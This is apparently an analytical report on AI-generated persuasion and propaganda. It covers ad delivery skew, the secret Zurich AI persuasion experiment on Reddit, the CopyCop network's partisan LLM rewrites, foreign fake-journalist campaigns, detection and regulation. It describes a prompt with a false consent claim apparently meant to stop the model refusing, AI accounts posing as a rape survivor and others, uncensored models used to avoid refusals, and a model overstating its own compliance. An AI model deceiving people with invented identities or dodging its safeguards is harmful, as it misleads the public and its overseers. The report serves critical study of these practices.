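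An advertiser who wants to reach only women can also use campaign settings, which is easier than choosing the right adjectives. *Meta offers creative targeting for ads* (Hutchinson, 2026) describes a new feature that lets advertising software set different ages and genders for different parts of a campaign. Using an ad's wording to steer it toward an audience therefore matters most where laws or company rules forbid such settings, or where the advertiser does not intend to exclude anyone.

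The unintended case may become more common as advertisers hand over more decisions. With Advantage+, Meta's set of automated tools, advertisers supply a goal, a budget, a country and their material, and the system decides who sees which version (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining Advantage+*). A charity could upload one appeal for pensioners and one for students without realizing that the first was reaching few pensioners.

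For political campaigns, the cost of reaching people who disagree may be the greater concern. When Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues aimed ads at conservative users, 1,000 views of an ad for Bernie Sanders cost $15.39, compared with $10.98 for a Donald Trump ad. A model that makes a message sound more partisan could raise the price of showing it to the other side. This is an inference from older ads, because the GR20 test contained nothing political.

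The GR20 ads were set to maximize engagement, and the delivery results might also look different with another goal. *Into the Unknown* (2026) followed two real campaigns by one agency for 31 weeks. The campaign set to maximize clicks was consistently shown more to men, who also clicked more often. The one set to maximize conversions, such as purchases or sign-ups, had no consistent skew.

El Fraihi and colleagues used one platform, one country and three models from 2024. Stronger models might write tailored ads that people like better, so the engagement results could be out of date. The delivery results depend less on writing quality, since any model can begin an ad with "Women", and more on Meta's software, which changes often. Meta introduced GEM in 2025, possibly after these ads ran, so the same 12 texts might now reach a different mix of people.

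## The undisclosed experiment on Reddit's ChangeMyView forum

From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich used AI accounts to answer posts on Reddit's ChangeMyView forum. They wanted to find out how well language models persuade people outside the laboratory. The forum's users had no warning, unlike people who saw the GR20 ads on Facebook, who could tell they were seeing advertising.

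For some replies, the models received personal details that another model had guessed from the poster's history. These details made little measurable difference. The accounts also posed as a rape victim and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others, but the researchers never tested whether this helped.

### From post to reply

A ChangeMyView user posts an opinion with the reasons for it, and every direct reply must challenge some part of it. If a reply makes the poster reconsider, the poster can award it a "delta", a public mark of credit. The researchers described their procedure in an anonymous extended abstract, *Can AI Change Your View?*:

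1. A model with web search removed posts that required knowledge of events after 2023.
2. The researchers randomly assigned each remaining post to one of three conditions, balancing them by topic and reading difficulty.
3. In the condition with personal details, a model read the poster's last 100 posts and comments and guessed the person's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics.
4. The writing models produced 16 drafts.
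5. Another model compared the drafts two at a time, as in a knockout tournament, until one was left.
6. An account posted the winner after a random delay of at least ten minutes.

The generic replies and those with personal details came from a mix of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1. In the third condition, the replies came from a version of GPT-4o that the researchers had trained on past comments that had earned deltas.

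Deltas don't measure how much the posters' attitudes changed, because a delta can mark either a small concession or a complete reversal, and nobody recorded the posters' opinions before and after. The posters had also asked for counter-arguments, so the rates at which they awarded deltas don't apply to voters who don't want to hear any.

### Guessing the reader's identity

Most of the trials of tailored political messages used details that participants had given about themselves. In this experiment, the researchers took such details from people's posting histories without asking. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reproduces the prompt, in which the researchers told the model to look for clues such as mentions of retirement, regional slang and local sports teams, and allowed it to answer "unknown" for any attribute.

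The researchers also wrote in the prompt that the users had given informed consent and that the model need not worry about ethics or privacy. The users had not consented, and these statements were probably meant to stop the model from refusing.

The researchers defended the profiling by saying that it covered only broad attributes and that a two-step process protected privacy, according to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*. They did not report checking how often the guesses were right.

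### Two extra deltas

The researchers answered 1,061 posts and discarded those that were later deleted, which left 478. The table shows how often a comment earned a delta.

| Comments | What the writer had to work with | Earned a delta | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI with personal details | The post and five guessed attributes | 18.0% | 13–25% |
| Generic AI | The post | 16.8% | 12–23% |
| AI tuned to the forum's style | The post and training on successful comments | 9.0% | 5–14% |
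| Human baseline | Whatever each person knew | 2.7% | 2–3% |

The intervals for the first two rows overlap almost completely. They imply about 160 posts in each condition, so the personalized replies earned roughly two more deltas, 29 against 27. The difference is 1.2 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 8 points, so the personal details could have made the replies substantially more or less persuasive. The result is not good evidence for The Decoder's claim that the personalized replies were the most persuasive.

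Wrong guesses about the posters may have hidden a benefit from personalization, although Hackenburg and Margetts found no advantage even when readers had supplied the details themselves. A simpler explanation is that each poster had written out an opinion and the reasons for it, so even the generic replies were already tailored, as replies in a conversation are.

Training on the forum's successful comments seems to have made the replies less persuasive. The tuned model's replies earned deltas about half as often as the generic ones, a difference that just reaches the usual threshold for statistical significance. But the tuned condition used only GPT-4o while the generic one used three models, so the training may not be the only cause.

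Discarding 55% of the posts could have distorted all these rates, since the deletions came after the replies. People who were unimpressed by the replies may have been more likely to delete their posts, which would make the AI look more persuasive than it was. Even if none of the deleted posts had produced a delta, the three AI conditions together would have earned deltas on about 6.6% of posts, still more than twice the human rate.

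### The comparison with human commenters

The researchers concluded that the AI replies were three to six times as persuasive as human ones, but their random assignment covered only the three AI conditions. Human users chose which posts to answer, when to answer and how much effort to put in, and the baseline includes anyone who quickly wrote a sentence or two. The researchers also don't say whether they removed posts about recent events from the human baseline, as they did for the AI.

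They dealt with some of these problems. The results held when they allowed for how quickly a comment appeared. They counted a human comment as successful if a delta appeared anywhere in the discussion below it, which favors the humans. They also compared the AI with individual users who had posted at least 30 comments in the year before the experiment. The replies with personal details ranked above 99% of these users, and the generic replies above 98%. This makes it less likely that careless commenters explain the AI's advantage, but regular users still chose which discussions to join.

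Choosing the best of 16 drafts gave the AI another advantage. If the persuasiveness of the drafts follows a bell curve, the best of 16 will on average be 1.77 standard deviations better than a typical draft. The judging model could only estimate persuasiveness. If its ratings had a correlation of 0.5 with actual persuasiveness, the draft it chose would on average be about 0.9 standard deviations better than a typical one.

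All three AI conditions used this selection, so it doesn't explain the differences between them. But because of it, 16.8% is the success rate of the whole procedure, not of a single chatbot answer. A campaign could copy the procedure cheaply, so the figure is relevant to misuse, even though it is a poor measure of how AI writing compares with human writing.

Researchers can compare AI and human persuaders more fairly when participants consent. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports four experiments in which software randomly assigned people to chat with an AI or a human persuader, without telling them which. The AI was more persuasive there too. The Zurich result may therefore be correct about which persuades better, but its sixfold gap is not a reliable estimate of the size of the AI's advantage.

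### The identities the accounts claimed

One account described itself as a male survivor of statutory rape who had been 15 at the time. Another, writing "as a Black man", dismissed Black Lives Matter as a movement spread by algorithms and media corporations. A third claimed to work at a domestic violence shelter. All three comments appear in 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*. Other accounts posed as a trauma counselor and a former surrogate mother.

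The models appear to have invented these particular identities, but with the researchers' permission. Willison (2025), in *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments*, quotes a planning document whose prompt told the model it was "allowed to make up a persona" and share details of its past experiences. The quoted instructions don't specify a rape victim or a Black man. They also forbid lying about "facts and real events", which is hard to reconcile with an invented assault. The researchers said they had reviewed every comment for harm, so a person allowed each of these claims to be posted.

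On ChangeMyView, the models could choose and announce whatever identity suited the argument. In their experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues instead gave GPT-4 a partisan author persona in the prompt and told it to keep that identity hidden.

*How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) used Llama 3.3 to label 1,532 comments that the forum's moderators had released. It found first-person identity claims in 42.9% of them. Only 3.9% cited formal credentials, while 64.7% appealed to personal experience, which readers can rarely check. Jaidka and Ahmed reviewed 100 of the identity labels and found no systematic errors.

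They also report that 46.1% of comments refer to the reader's identity, but this is a poor measure of tailoring because their examples include "Teenagers" and "American tourists", which are groups under discussion that the reader doesn't necessarily belong to.

The Decoder suggests that the false identities were part of the condition with personal details. If the labels are roughly right and each condition produced about a third of the comments, that condition can't account for all of the false identities, because even if every comment in it had claimed one, the total would have been only about 33%.

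Nobody can tell from the experiment whether the invented identities persuaded anyone. To test that, the researchers would have had to allow them for a random half of the posts and forbid them for the rest. Comparing the released comments with and without invented identities wouldn't isolate their effect, because a model is more likely to pose as a survivor in a discussion of sexual violence than in one about teachers' pay, and posters may award deltas more readily on one subject than on the other. The released data also doesn't include the condition each comment came from.

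Willison points out that the false identities also undermine the comparison with humans, because people who are allowed to invent a life story may be more persuasive than people who stick to the truth, with or without AI.

### The argument over consent

The researchers argued that secrecy was essential because, unlike the targets of a real influence operation, participants in ordinary persuasion experiments are often paid and know they are being studied. "An unaware setting was necessary," they wrote in a reply to forum users, which Ho (2025) quotes in *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum*.

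This is a stronger reason for not warning each poster than for not asking the moderators. ChangeMyView bans undisclosed AI comments, and the moderators said they would have refused permission. They pointed out that OpenAI had studied persuasion with a downloaded copy of the forum's discussions. That method involves no deception, but it can't show how a live poster would respond. Velez and colleagues later used partial disclosure, recruiting people who knew they were using a chatbot but not that it would try to change their views.

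The two sides also disagreed about who could be harmed. The university first told the moderators that the risks, "e.g. trauma etc.", were minimal and that suppressing the results would be disproportionate. Critics quoted in Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) thought this assessment far too narrow. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist, rejected the idea that deceiving people without consent is low-risk. Sara Gilbert, who directs research at Cornell's Citizens and Technology Lab, worried about harm to the forum, which depends on people believing they are arguing with other people.

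Angeliki Kerasidou, an Oxford bioethicist, told Ho that a study's social value can sometimes justify deception. By that standard, the design flaws matter ethically too. The experiment showed that AI replies could earn deltas on a real forum without users raising the alarm. But it could not measure the effect of the false identities, its most intrusive feature, and it estimated the effect of the profiling very imprecisely.

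### What became of the study

The abstract states that the university's ethics committee approved the study. According to the university, however, the committee reviewed the project after an application in April 2024 and called this part of it "exceptionally challenging". It advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules in full, but this advice was not binding. The moderators also complained that the researchers had later moved to personalized arguments without another ethics review.

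The researchers told the moderators about the experiment in March 2025, after it had ended, and the moderators told the forum on April 26. The moderators also filed a complaint, and the university gave the lead researcher a formal warning. Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level", and the company banned the accounts and announced formal legal demands.

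According to the abstract, users never said they suspected AI had written the comments, but the researchers told the forum that Reddit had hidden the posts of 21 of their 34 accounts within two weeks. Reddit may have reacted to how the accounts behaved rather than to the text of their comments. If the published rates include comments that nobody could see, they understate how persuasive the visible ones were.

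Within days of the announcement, the researchers decided not to publish. They offered a full apology and said they had permanently stopped using the data, as Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study* reports. The university said its authorities would investigate and promised stricter reviews, including consulting online communities before such experiments. Jaidka and Ahmed's June 2026 account mentions the formal warning but not a result of that investigation or a lawsuit by Reddit.

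## CopyCop: news articles rewritten with partisan instructions

Outsiders rarely see the prompts behind covert propaganda. CopyCop, a Russia-linked network of fake news websites, is an exception because its operators repeatedly published parts of their prompts, or the model's comments on them, along with the articles. The first detailed account, *Russia-Linked CopyCop Uses LLMs to Weaponize Influence Content at Scale* (2024), came from Insikt Group, the research division of the security company Recorded Future. Insikt Group found that the operators took articles from real news organizations, had a language model rewrite them with a political slant, and posted them on sites with names such as the Miami Chronicle.

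The leaks are good evidence of what the operators wanted. But the model did not always comply, and few people seem to have shared the rewritten articles.

### Instructions left in the articles

More than 90 articles on a site called Great British Geopolitics contained the same request for the model to take a conservative stance against the "liberal policies of the Macron administration" and in favor of working-class French citizens. All of these articles came from the French newspaper La Croix or the French broadcaster TV5Monde.

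An article in the Miami Chronicle about NATO's weapons ended with a model-generated note that the text used a conservative tone, as the user had requested. The original article came from the Russian news site Gazeta.ru. Another leaked note listed who should look good, including Republicans, Donald Trump, Robert F. Kennedy Jr. and Russia, and who should look bad, including Democrats, Joe Biden, big corporations and the drug industry.

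Such leaks are a small and unusual sample. The network had published over 19,000 articles by March 2024, and those with the Macron request made up about half a percent. The operators may well have used the same request for other articles without it appearing in the published text. The remark about tone and the list of heroes and villains are the model's descriptions of its instructions, which may not match the original wording.

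### Slant, audience and byline

Insikt Group treats the Macron request as evidence that the operators tailored articles to particular audiences. But working-class French people are the group whose side the article should take, not necessarily its readers, and the articles appeared on a site with a British name. The request therefore sets a political position without clearly describing an audience. It also doesn't include an author persona, since a model can take a conservative stance without pretending to be anyone.

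The choice of websites and source articles is better evidence of the intended audience. Insikt Group's *Russia-Linked CopyCop Expands to Cover US Elections, Target Political Leaders* (2024) lists 120 new sites, nearly all registered within three days in May 2024. Many had names such as Red State Report or Patriotic Pulse. The sites aimed at Americans copied mainly from conservative outlets such as Breitbart and the New York Post. A rewrite of a Breitbart article is likely to sound conservative even if the prompt doesn't mention politics.

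Insikt Group counted 1,041 invented journalists on the new sites, usually ten per site. A model almost certainly wrote their biographies, which repeat phrases such as "is an accomplished journalist". Bylines can make a website look like a newspaper without affecting the text of its articles, and there is no sign that the model wrote any article *as* one of these people.

### From commercial models to the network's own

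In early 2024, traces in the articles pointed to OpenAI's models. By the time of Insikt Group's *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025), the operators had probably switched to models running on their own servers. A company can't cut off access to a downloaded model by banning the user's account.

Much of the evidence comes from John Mark Dougan, an American in Moscow who very likely runs the sites. At a meeting there in January 2025, he complained that no good models existed for amplifying Russian news and mentioned an uncensored version of Meta's Llama. In a French television interview, his screen showed code for running models locally. According to the Washington Post and the US Treasury, Russian military intelligence helped pay for the servers.

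One leaked passage included a knowledge cutoff of January 2023, close to the March 2023 cutoff of the smallest Llama 3 model. Insikt Group named two uncensored versions as likely candidates, partly because they were the most popular. This is reasonable evidence that the network runs its own models, but weaker evidence about which ones, since the cutoff dates in models' output are often wrong.

Removing a model's tendency to refuse can also make it worse at following instructions, which may help explain why the leaks continued. One published passage contained the model's reply that its input text was unclear, along with a request for more context.

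Insikt Group linked 12 websites to the CopyCop network in spring 2024 and found at least 300 new ones in the first nine months of 2025, including sites in Turkish, Ukrainian and Swahili.

### A checklist with ten instructions

*Propaganda Forensics* (Icard, Vuichard and colleagues, 2026) examines 2,646 French articles, dated December 2024 to December 2025, from 84 of the network's sites. It attributes them to Storm-1516, a pro-Russian operation that spreads its stories largely through CopyCop. Insikt Group uses the two names interchangeably.

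The researchers had a language model search the articles for leaks. It found them in 238 articles, or 9% of the total, on 50 of the 84 sites. In 115 of these articles, the writing model had commented on its task, for example by noting that the original didn't mention Macron. Another 81 contained a claimed identity, and 42 contained stray English.

These counts are approximate because the researchers did not check the search against human labels. One of their examples of stray English, "Subscribe to get the latest posts sent to your email", is standard text in a WordPress sign-up form, so the website's software may have added it.

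The claimed identities are the closest thing to an author persona in the leaks, but they are professional rather than political or demographic. Most were of an expert with over 30 years of experience. They appeared mainly on one website, in articles about data breaches and online scandals.

The most revealing leak is a checklist at the top of an article about Jeffrey Epstein, in which the model reported on its compliance with ten instructions:

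- Three were about rewriting: extract the article, put it in French, and change the wording while keeping the substance and the people in it.
- Two were about what to leave out: other media, and anyone the original didn't mention.
- Five were about politics: condemn Macron, Volodymyr Zelensky and Ukraine's military leadership, dwell on France's economic problems if the original mentioned them, and speak well of Vladimir Putin.

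None of the ten describes a reader, so the checklist is evidence of a political slant but not of tailoring to a group.

The model's account of its own work was also overstated. The article praises Putin's "clear-sighted and objective vision" and mildly criticizes Zelensky and Ukraine's military leaders, but it never mentions Macron. The model's output cited the words "We firmly oppose" as proof that the article condemned him, but in the article those words refer to conspiracy theories. Even an exact copy of a prompt would therefore not reliably show what the published article argues.

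### Comparison with mainstream news

Icard and colleagues compared the articles with 2,385 by human journalists on similar subjects, from 12 sources supplied by the French press group SIPA Ouest-France.

| Measure | Mainstream press | CopyCop |
|---|---|---|
| Quotation score | 0.32 | 0.11 |
| Subjectivity score | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| Objectivity score | 0.74 | 0.55 |
| Articles sharing more than half their sentences with another article | 2.5% | 10% |

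The quotation score is the share of sentences that contain a quotation. The objectivity score compares markers of fact, mostly names, dates and numbers, with markers of opinion, such as evaluative adjectives and the word "we". A hypothetical article with 15 markers of fact and 5 of opinion would score 15 ÷ 20, or 0.75, while one with 11 and 9 would score 0.55.

CopyCop's articles were also significantly vaguer and more negative. Four sentiment measurement tools showed the negativity, and the one trained specifically for this task showed it increasing towards the end of the articles. One article blamed Macron's government for ignoring thefts of expensive bicycles and so worsening an "already critical economic situation".

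The difference in objectivity appeared in 19 of the 20 most common topics. The exception was the Epstein scandal, the subject of the article with the checklist.

Icard and colleagues think the leaked instructions partly explain these differences. They acknowledge that the two sets also differ in who wrote them, for what purpose and for which outlets. The study doesn't include rewrites of the same source articles by the same model without political instructions, which would be the equivalent of a generic message. A model that paraphrases an article to avoid copying it will probably drop quotations and details anyway. The checklist's ban on references to other media also doesn't amount to a ban on quoting politicians or witnesses.

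The negativity fits the instructions to condemn people more directly. But some of it may have come from the source articles, since the operators could choose already hostile ones.

### Which models wrote the articles

To test the suspicion about Llama, Icard and colleagues used a method called RAIDAR. It assumes that a model asked to rewrite a text will change it less if a model wrote it than if a person did. Seven models rewrote every article in both sets, each using seven different prompts. The researchers then measured the similarity between each original and its rewrite:

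similarity = 1 − (number of single-character edits ÷ length of the longer text)

If a 1,000-character article needs 300 edits to become its rewrite, and the rewrite is no longer than the original, the similarity is 0.70.

As predicted, all three Llama models that Insikt Group had suspected changed CopyCop's articles less than they changed mainstream articles. So did a Mistral model and Zephyr, which is based on Mistral, although nobody had suspected either. The difference was largest for the Mistral model. Qwen showed no significant difference, and Gemma changed CopyCop's articles more than the mainstream ones.

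The result is consistent with Llama 3 but doesn't rule out other models. The network may also have used Mistral models, as the researchers suggest, or Llama and Mistral models may respond similarly to AI-written text. Testing the method on articles from known models would show whether it can distinguish the two families. The evidence that AI wrote many of the articles is much stronger, because the leaks independently support it.

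### Large output, little attention

As of early June 2024, Insikt Group found little or no amplification of the AI-written articles on social media, except for those on one new French site. Stories apparently written by people did much better. One falsely claimed that Zelensky had bought Highgrove, a former home of King Charles, and a single post about it got over 250,000 views in 24 hours.

The pattern was similar in 2025. Of 35 new sites aimed at Americans, only six had carried the network's own fabricated stories or appeared on social media by September. The other 29 had only republished rewritten news. Insikt Group published no visitor numbers for the sites, but their readership was probably small.

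The rewritten articles may serve mainly to make the sites look legitimate, since a forged document or fake interview is more convincing on a site with hundreds of ordinary-looking articles. The operators also use AI on the fabricated stories. One "exclusive" about Russian plans to attack Ukrainian cities ended with a note from the model describing the article's tone as "objective and factual".

The articles may also reach other AI systems through web searches or training data. Insikt Group reports that Dougan has described this as a goal, but it doesn't measure whether he has succeeded. If he has, a lack of human readers would matter less.

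Insikt Group also rates CopyCop's stories on the Breakout Scale, which has six categories for how far an influence operation spreads. The stories routinely reach categories three and four, and some have reached five. These ratings, like view counts, don't measure whether the stories change readers' attitudes. Nobody has tested the slanted rewrites on readers. In the experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, having GPT-4 role-play as a partisan made its messages little or no more persuasive.

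### Fake journalists in real newspapers

OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published in October 2026, describes a Russian campaign and an Iranian one. Unlike CopyCop's invented journalists, those in the Iranian campaign had to convince editors, which gave them access to the existing readers of real publications.

The Iranian operators used seven invented authors to place almost 100 articles. *Iran's Borrowed Faces* (Mina, 2026) reports that one of them, "Ervin B. Hoskins", warned Americans in a small Florida newspaper about the consequences of war with Iran, and that other pieces under this name appeared in Daily Kos and Middle East Monitor. The operators used ChatGPT to edit the articles and pitch them to publications (CNA, *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation*, 2026), and neither task requires the model to write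 as Hoskins.

The Russian operators relied on looking like experts. They ran a "Social Research Center" that claimed to study the Indian diaspora in Latin America, and used ChatGPT to create fake leaked documents. Local employees, who apparently didn't know whom they were working for, produced much of the center's published research themselves (Antoniuk, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, 2026). In August, OpenAI had also banned Russian accounts that promoted a self-described "expert community" in Israel (OpenAI, *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia*, 2026).

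OpenAI rated the two campaigns in its October report 4 and 5 out of 6 for severity. Johnson (2026) notes in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks to influence Western* that these were the first it had classed as high-impact. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) reports that placing stories in established media appeared to reach a wider audience than posting from fake social media accounts.

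Little of this reach is clearly due to AI. The people running the Russian accounts seem to have used ChatGPT mostly to write reports to their superiors. Some of the claimed successes come from internal reports, whose writers had a reason to exaggerate, though OpenAI also investigated the impact itself. DiResta (2026) argues in *Production, Persuasion, and Power* that AI can increase the quantity and quality of foreign influence campaigns, but that their effect on public opinion remains uncertain.

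### Detecting text written for a group

Investigators can't rely on operators to keep publishing their prompts. Insikt Group was already finding fewer traces of AI in CopyCop's articles by June 2024. The alternative is software that detects machine-written text, but tailoring a text to a group might make it harder to detect.

For *Evaluation of Multilingual LLMs Personalized Text Generation Capabilities*, Macko (2026) had sixteen downloadable models write 17,280 social media texts in ten languages, most of them Central European. The texts supported or opposed six pieces of disinformation, such as the claim that planes spray "chemtrails". The prompts asked for texts aimed at European conservatives, city dwellers or no particular group. Macko also cites earlier studies in which models were sometimes less likely to refuse requests tailored to a group.

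On average, three detectors recognized 75.4% of the texts written for no particular group, 75.9% of those written for city dwellers and 78.5% of those written for conservatives. Naming a group in the prompt therefore didn't help the texts escape detection. The texts for conservatives may have been easier to recognize because they contained the most noise, such as redundant material.

The results change when Macko sorts the texts by how well the models tailored them. With refusals and noisy texts removed, the detectors recognized about 72% of texts well tailored to a group and 80% of those not tailored. But this comparison also reflects differences between the models. Overall, the detectors recognized only 56% of texts by Gemma 3 27B, one of the best models at tailoring, compared with 96% of those by the smallest Qwen model, which tailored much less well. A more capable model may be better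 at both tailoring and sounding human, without one causing the other.

Tailoring texts to a platform affected detection more. The detection rate fell from 93% for texts that didn't suit their platform at all to 67% for those that suited it best. Texts for X, formerly Twitter, were the hardest to detect, probably because short posts give a detector less text to analyze.

Rates also varied by language, from 72% in Ukrainian to 82% in Hungarian, with English at 75%. These differences are hard to interpret because the models wrote much better in English, and nearly a third of the texts in languages other than English and German contained noise. Models wrote all the texts, so the experiment can't show how often the detectors would wrongly flag text that a person wrote for the same audience.

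## Laws, company rules and technical fixes

CopyCop's operators could avoid OpenAI's rules by running their own models, but an ordinary campaign has a reputation and an advertising account to lose. A campaign supporting a childcare subsidy in a referendum, for instance, might ask a chatbot to write one message for women aged 18 to 24 and another for men aged 65 and over, then buy social media ads to show each message to its group.

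A chatbot company's rules may forbid prompts that use political or demographic personas to produce persuasion or ads. EU law barely regulates such prompts, but it limits the use of personal data to choose who sees the ads. US law mostly doesn't restrict political targeting, but it regulates faked pictures and voices in political ads, and discrimination in ads for housing, jobs and credit.

### Asking the model

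The version of OpenAI's *Usage policies* online in November 2025 prohibits political campaigning, lobbying and impersonation. The company's help page *Political Campaigning Restrictions*, updated in late August 2026, defines campaigning as generating or distributing "scaled campaign messaging" for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure. OpenAI may restrict the accounts of users who break the rule.

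The childcare messages are about a referendum, which is a ballot measure, so the rule covers their subject. The definition includes distribution, and the campaign plans to show the messages to thousands of people, so the request probably breaks the rule even though two short texts are hardly a large volume. However, the meaning of "scaled" is debatable. Messages in favor of clean energy in general, like those in Islam's audit, would fall outside this definition.

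The current policy's definition depends on scale and advocacy, so naming the two groups isn't what causes the problem. An older version, which the Mozilla Foundation quotes, banned campaign materials "personalized to or targeted at specific demographics". Scale is not a new concern. Kim Malfacini, who helped write OpenAI's rules, once told the New York Times that campaigns could use its tools and that "it's the scaled use that we are trying to disallow here", according to a post on the company's forum, *Clarification regarding political/electoral use of GPT products*.

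Other companies set different limits. Anthropic used to ban all campaign material, but in September 2025 it narrowed the ban to deceptive or disruptive uses and to voter targeting. Under that version, a campaign could ask Claude for a speech, but asking for separate messages for young women and older men would come close to voter targeting. Neither Google's December 2024 policy for its generative AI nor the policy Meta published with Llama 3.3 that month contains a general ban on campaign text.

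Google and Meta restrict the impersonation of real people. Their rules cover a fake endorsement by a known politician, but not an author persona such as "a retired teacher", which imitates no real person. A ban on deceit would better suit invented witnesses like those in the Reddit experiment.

The Mozilla Foundation tested whether OpenAI enforced its older rule, and produced personalized campaign ads in about five minutes with an ordinary ChatGPT Plus subscription. The model did not refuse, but the test did not show whether OpenAI would have noticed a real campaign later and restricted its account. Newer models may be stricter, since GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 refused many of Pauli and colleagues' requests for political arguments.

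### What EU law counts as targeting

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/900* (2024) sets rules for political advertising, most of which have applied since 10 October 2025 (Osborne Clarke, 2024). It expressly does not regulate the content of political ads. Its limits on targeting cover techniques that address an ad only to a particular person or group, or exclude them, "on the basis of the processing of personal data".

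Typing "women aged 18 to 24" into a prompt uses nobody's personal data. The campaign could print the resulting message on a leaflet and deliver it to every home in the country without falling under these limits. It could also put the message on a website that many young women read, as long as nobody used data about individual visitors to decide who saw it. According to the regulation's preamble, targeting usually comes with tailored content, but the binding definition doesn't mention content.

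The position changes when the campaign asks a platform to show the ad only to young women, because the platform then has to use what it knows about each person's age and gender. Article 18 allows this under three conditions:

- Whoever controls the data collected it from the person concerned.
- That person explicitly agreed to its use for political advertising, separately from any other consent.
- The technique involves no profiling with sensitive data, such as data about ethnicity, health, religion, sexual orientation or political opinions.

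Age and gender are not on the sensitive list, so the campaign could target young women who had consented to this, but not young Catholic women, even if they had consented. It also couldn't target anyone the platform knew to be at least a year below voting age.

In the microtargeting trials, researchers tailored messages to individuals rather than groups by putting each reader's own details into the prompt. If a campaign did this and sent each message only to the person it described, it would be using personal data to address an ad to one person, which fits the definition of targeting.

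Parties and non-profit bodies have an exemption for messages to their own members and subscribers, such as newsletters, but only if they don't use personal data to further select recipients "and the messages they receive". A party that emailed one version of its newsletter to young women and another to older men would apparently lose the exemption. This is one of the few rules under which tailoring the text, and not just choosing the audience, matters legally.

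The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) covers both commercial and political ads on online platforms. Some members of the European Parliament wanted it to ban all advertising based on profiling, but the final text bans such advertising only when it uses sensitive data or profiles children, according to DSA Observatory's *What does the DSA mean for online advertising and adtech?* The European Data Protection Board considers the ban on profiling with sensitive data to apply even when users give explicit consent, according to Pinsent Masons' *‘Rigid’ guidelines impact online platform advertising*.

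Neither ban would stop a platform from showing adult women an ad written for women. Naming a group in a prompt is not profiling, even if the group is a sensitive one such as "Muslim voters", so a campaign could write a message for that group and publish it to everybody. The platform that shows the ad has the duty not to use sensitive profiles.

Platforms don't always seem to comply. CDT's *Joint Statement against Xs Sensitive Ads Targeting* (2025) reports that researchers searched X's public ad records and found that major brands, public bodies and financial institutions had apparently targeted users by political opinion, religion and health. This is a campaigners' accusation rather than a ruling, but it rests on the platform's own records.

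### What readers learn, and who the platform picks

Under the EU regulation, each political ad must carry a label that identifies it as political, names its sponsor and states whether anyone used targeting or delivery techniques. A fuller notice must describe the groups targeted, the kinds of personal data involved, and any use of AI to target or deliver the ad, but it doesn't have to disclose that AI wrote the ad. A man of 70 could learn from the notice that the childcare campaign had aimed its message at older men, but not that a chatbot had written it or that young women saw a different one. The regulation also provides for a public archive, where a journalist could compare the two messages.

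An ad's wording can still matter legally when a platform decides who sees it. In the tests of hiking ads on Meta's platforms, text written for women lowered the share of men in the audience even though the advertiser did no targeting. The regulation also covers this kind of automated selection if it relies on personal data, and requires the same consent. According to its preamble, delivery can depend on an ad's content and can have effects the sponsor didn't intend.

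The regulation limits the data platforms can use to decide who sees a message, but it doesn't prohibit skewed delivery. If everyone consented to the use of their data, a platform could still deliver the childcare message almost entirely to women. The preamble only encourages platforms to reduce discrimination in delivery.

Skews by political opinion raise a harder problem. Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues found that Facebook showed Democratic ads mostly to Democrats even when the advertiser chose the same audience for every ad. According to the preamble, profiling counts as sensitive if it sorts people by political belief, even when it starts from ordinary data and gets the belief wrong. A court might have to decide whether predicting who will click on a party's ad counts as inferring their politics. Google and Meta avoided the issue by ending political advertising in the EU in the autumn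 of 2025, so the campaign might have to advertise elsewhere.

### Housing, jobs and credit

No US federal law stops a campaign from aiming political ads at young women or older men. For some commercial ads, however, US law is stricter than the EU regulation in that it applies to the ad's wording.

The Fair Housing Act forbids housing ads that indicate a preference based on race, color, religion, sex, disability, family status or national origin. If a landlord asks a model for an apartment ad aimed at "single women without children" and publishes a line calling the building ideal for them, the ad may break the law even if everyone in the city sees it. Other federal laws restrict job ads that express a preference for one sex or exclude older workers, and forbid lenders from discriminating by sex, race, age or marital status.

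Credit rules do not cover savings slogans such as those in Yilmaz and Ashqar's study, because a savings account is not a loan. The same stereotypes in a mortgage ad would carry more legal risk.

Ad delivery can also cause discrimination in these markets. In a 2022 settlement with the US Justice Department over housing ads, Meta agreed to build a system that would make the audience an ad reached match the audience the advertiser had selected more closely by sex and estimated race. The system addresses skew in delivery, which would remain if only targeting options were banned.

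### AI labels in the 2026 midterms

American rules on AI in political ads mostly cover pictures and sound. By June 2026, more than 30 states had laws on AI-generated media that apply to political advertising, according to *AI Restrictions in Political Ads*, a briefing on the law firm Wiley's website. The most common type requires a visible or audible label on deepfakes, which show people doing or saying things they never did. Colorado and Washington also require a label in the file's metadata. These labeling laws would seldom apply to a text-only ad that a chatbot wrote for young women.

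Campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the November 2026 midterm elections, more than 3,000 times as much as in the 2024 elections, according to a Poynter count cited in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026). This figure covers the cost of showing the ads, not of making them.

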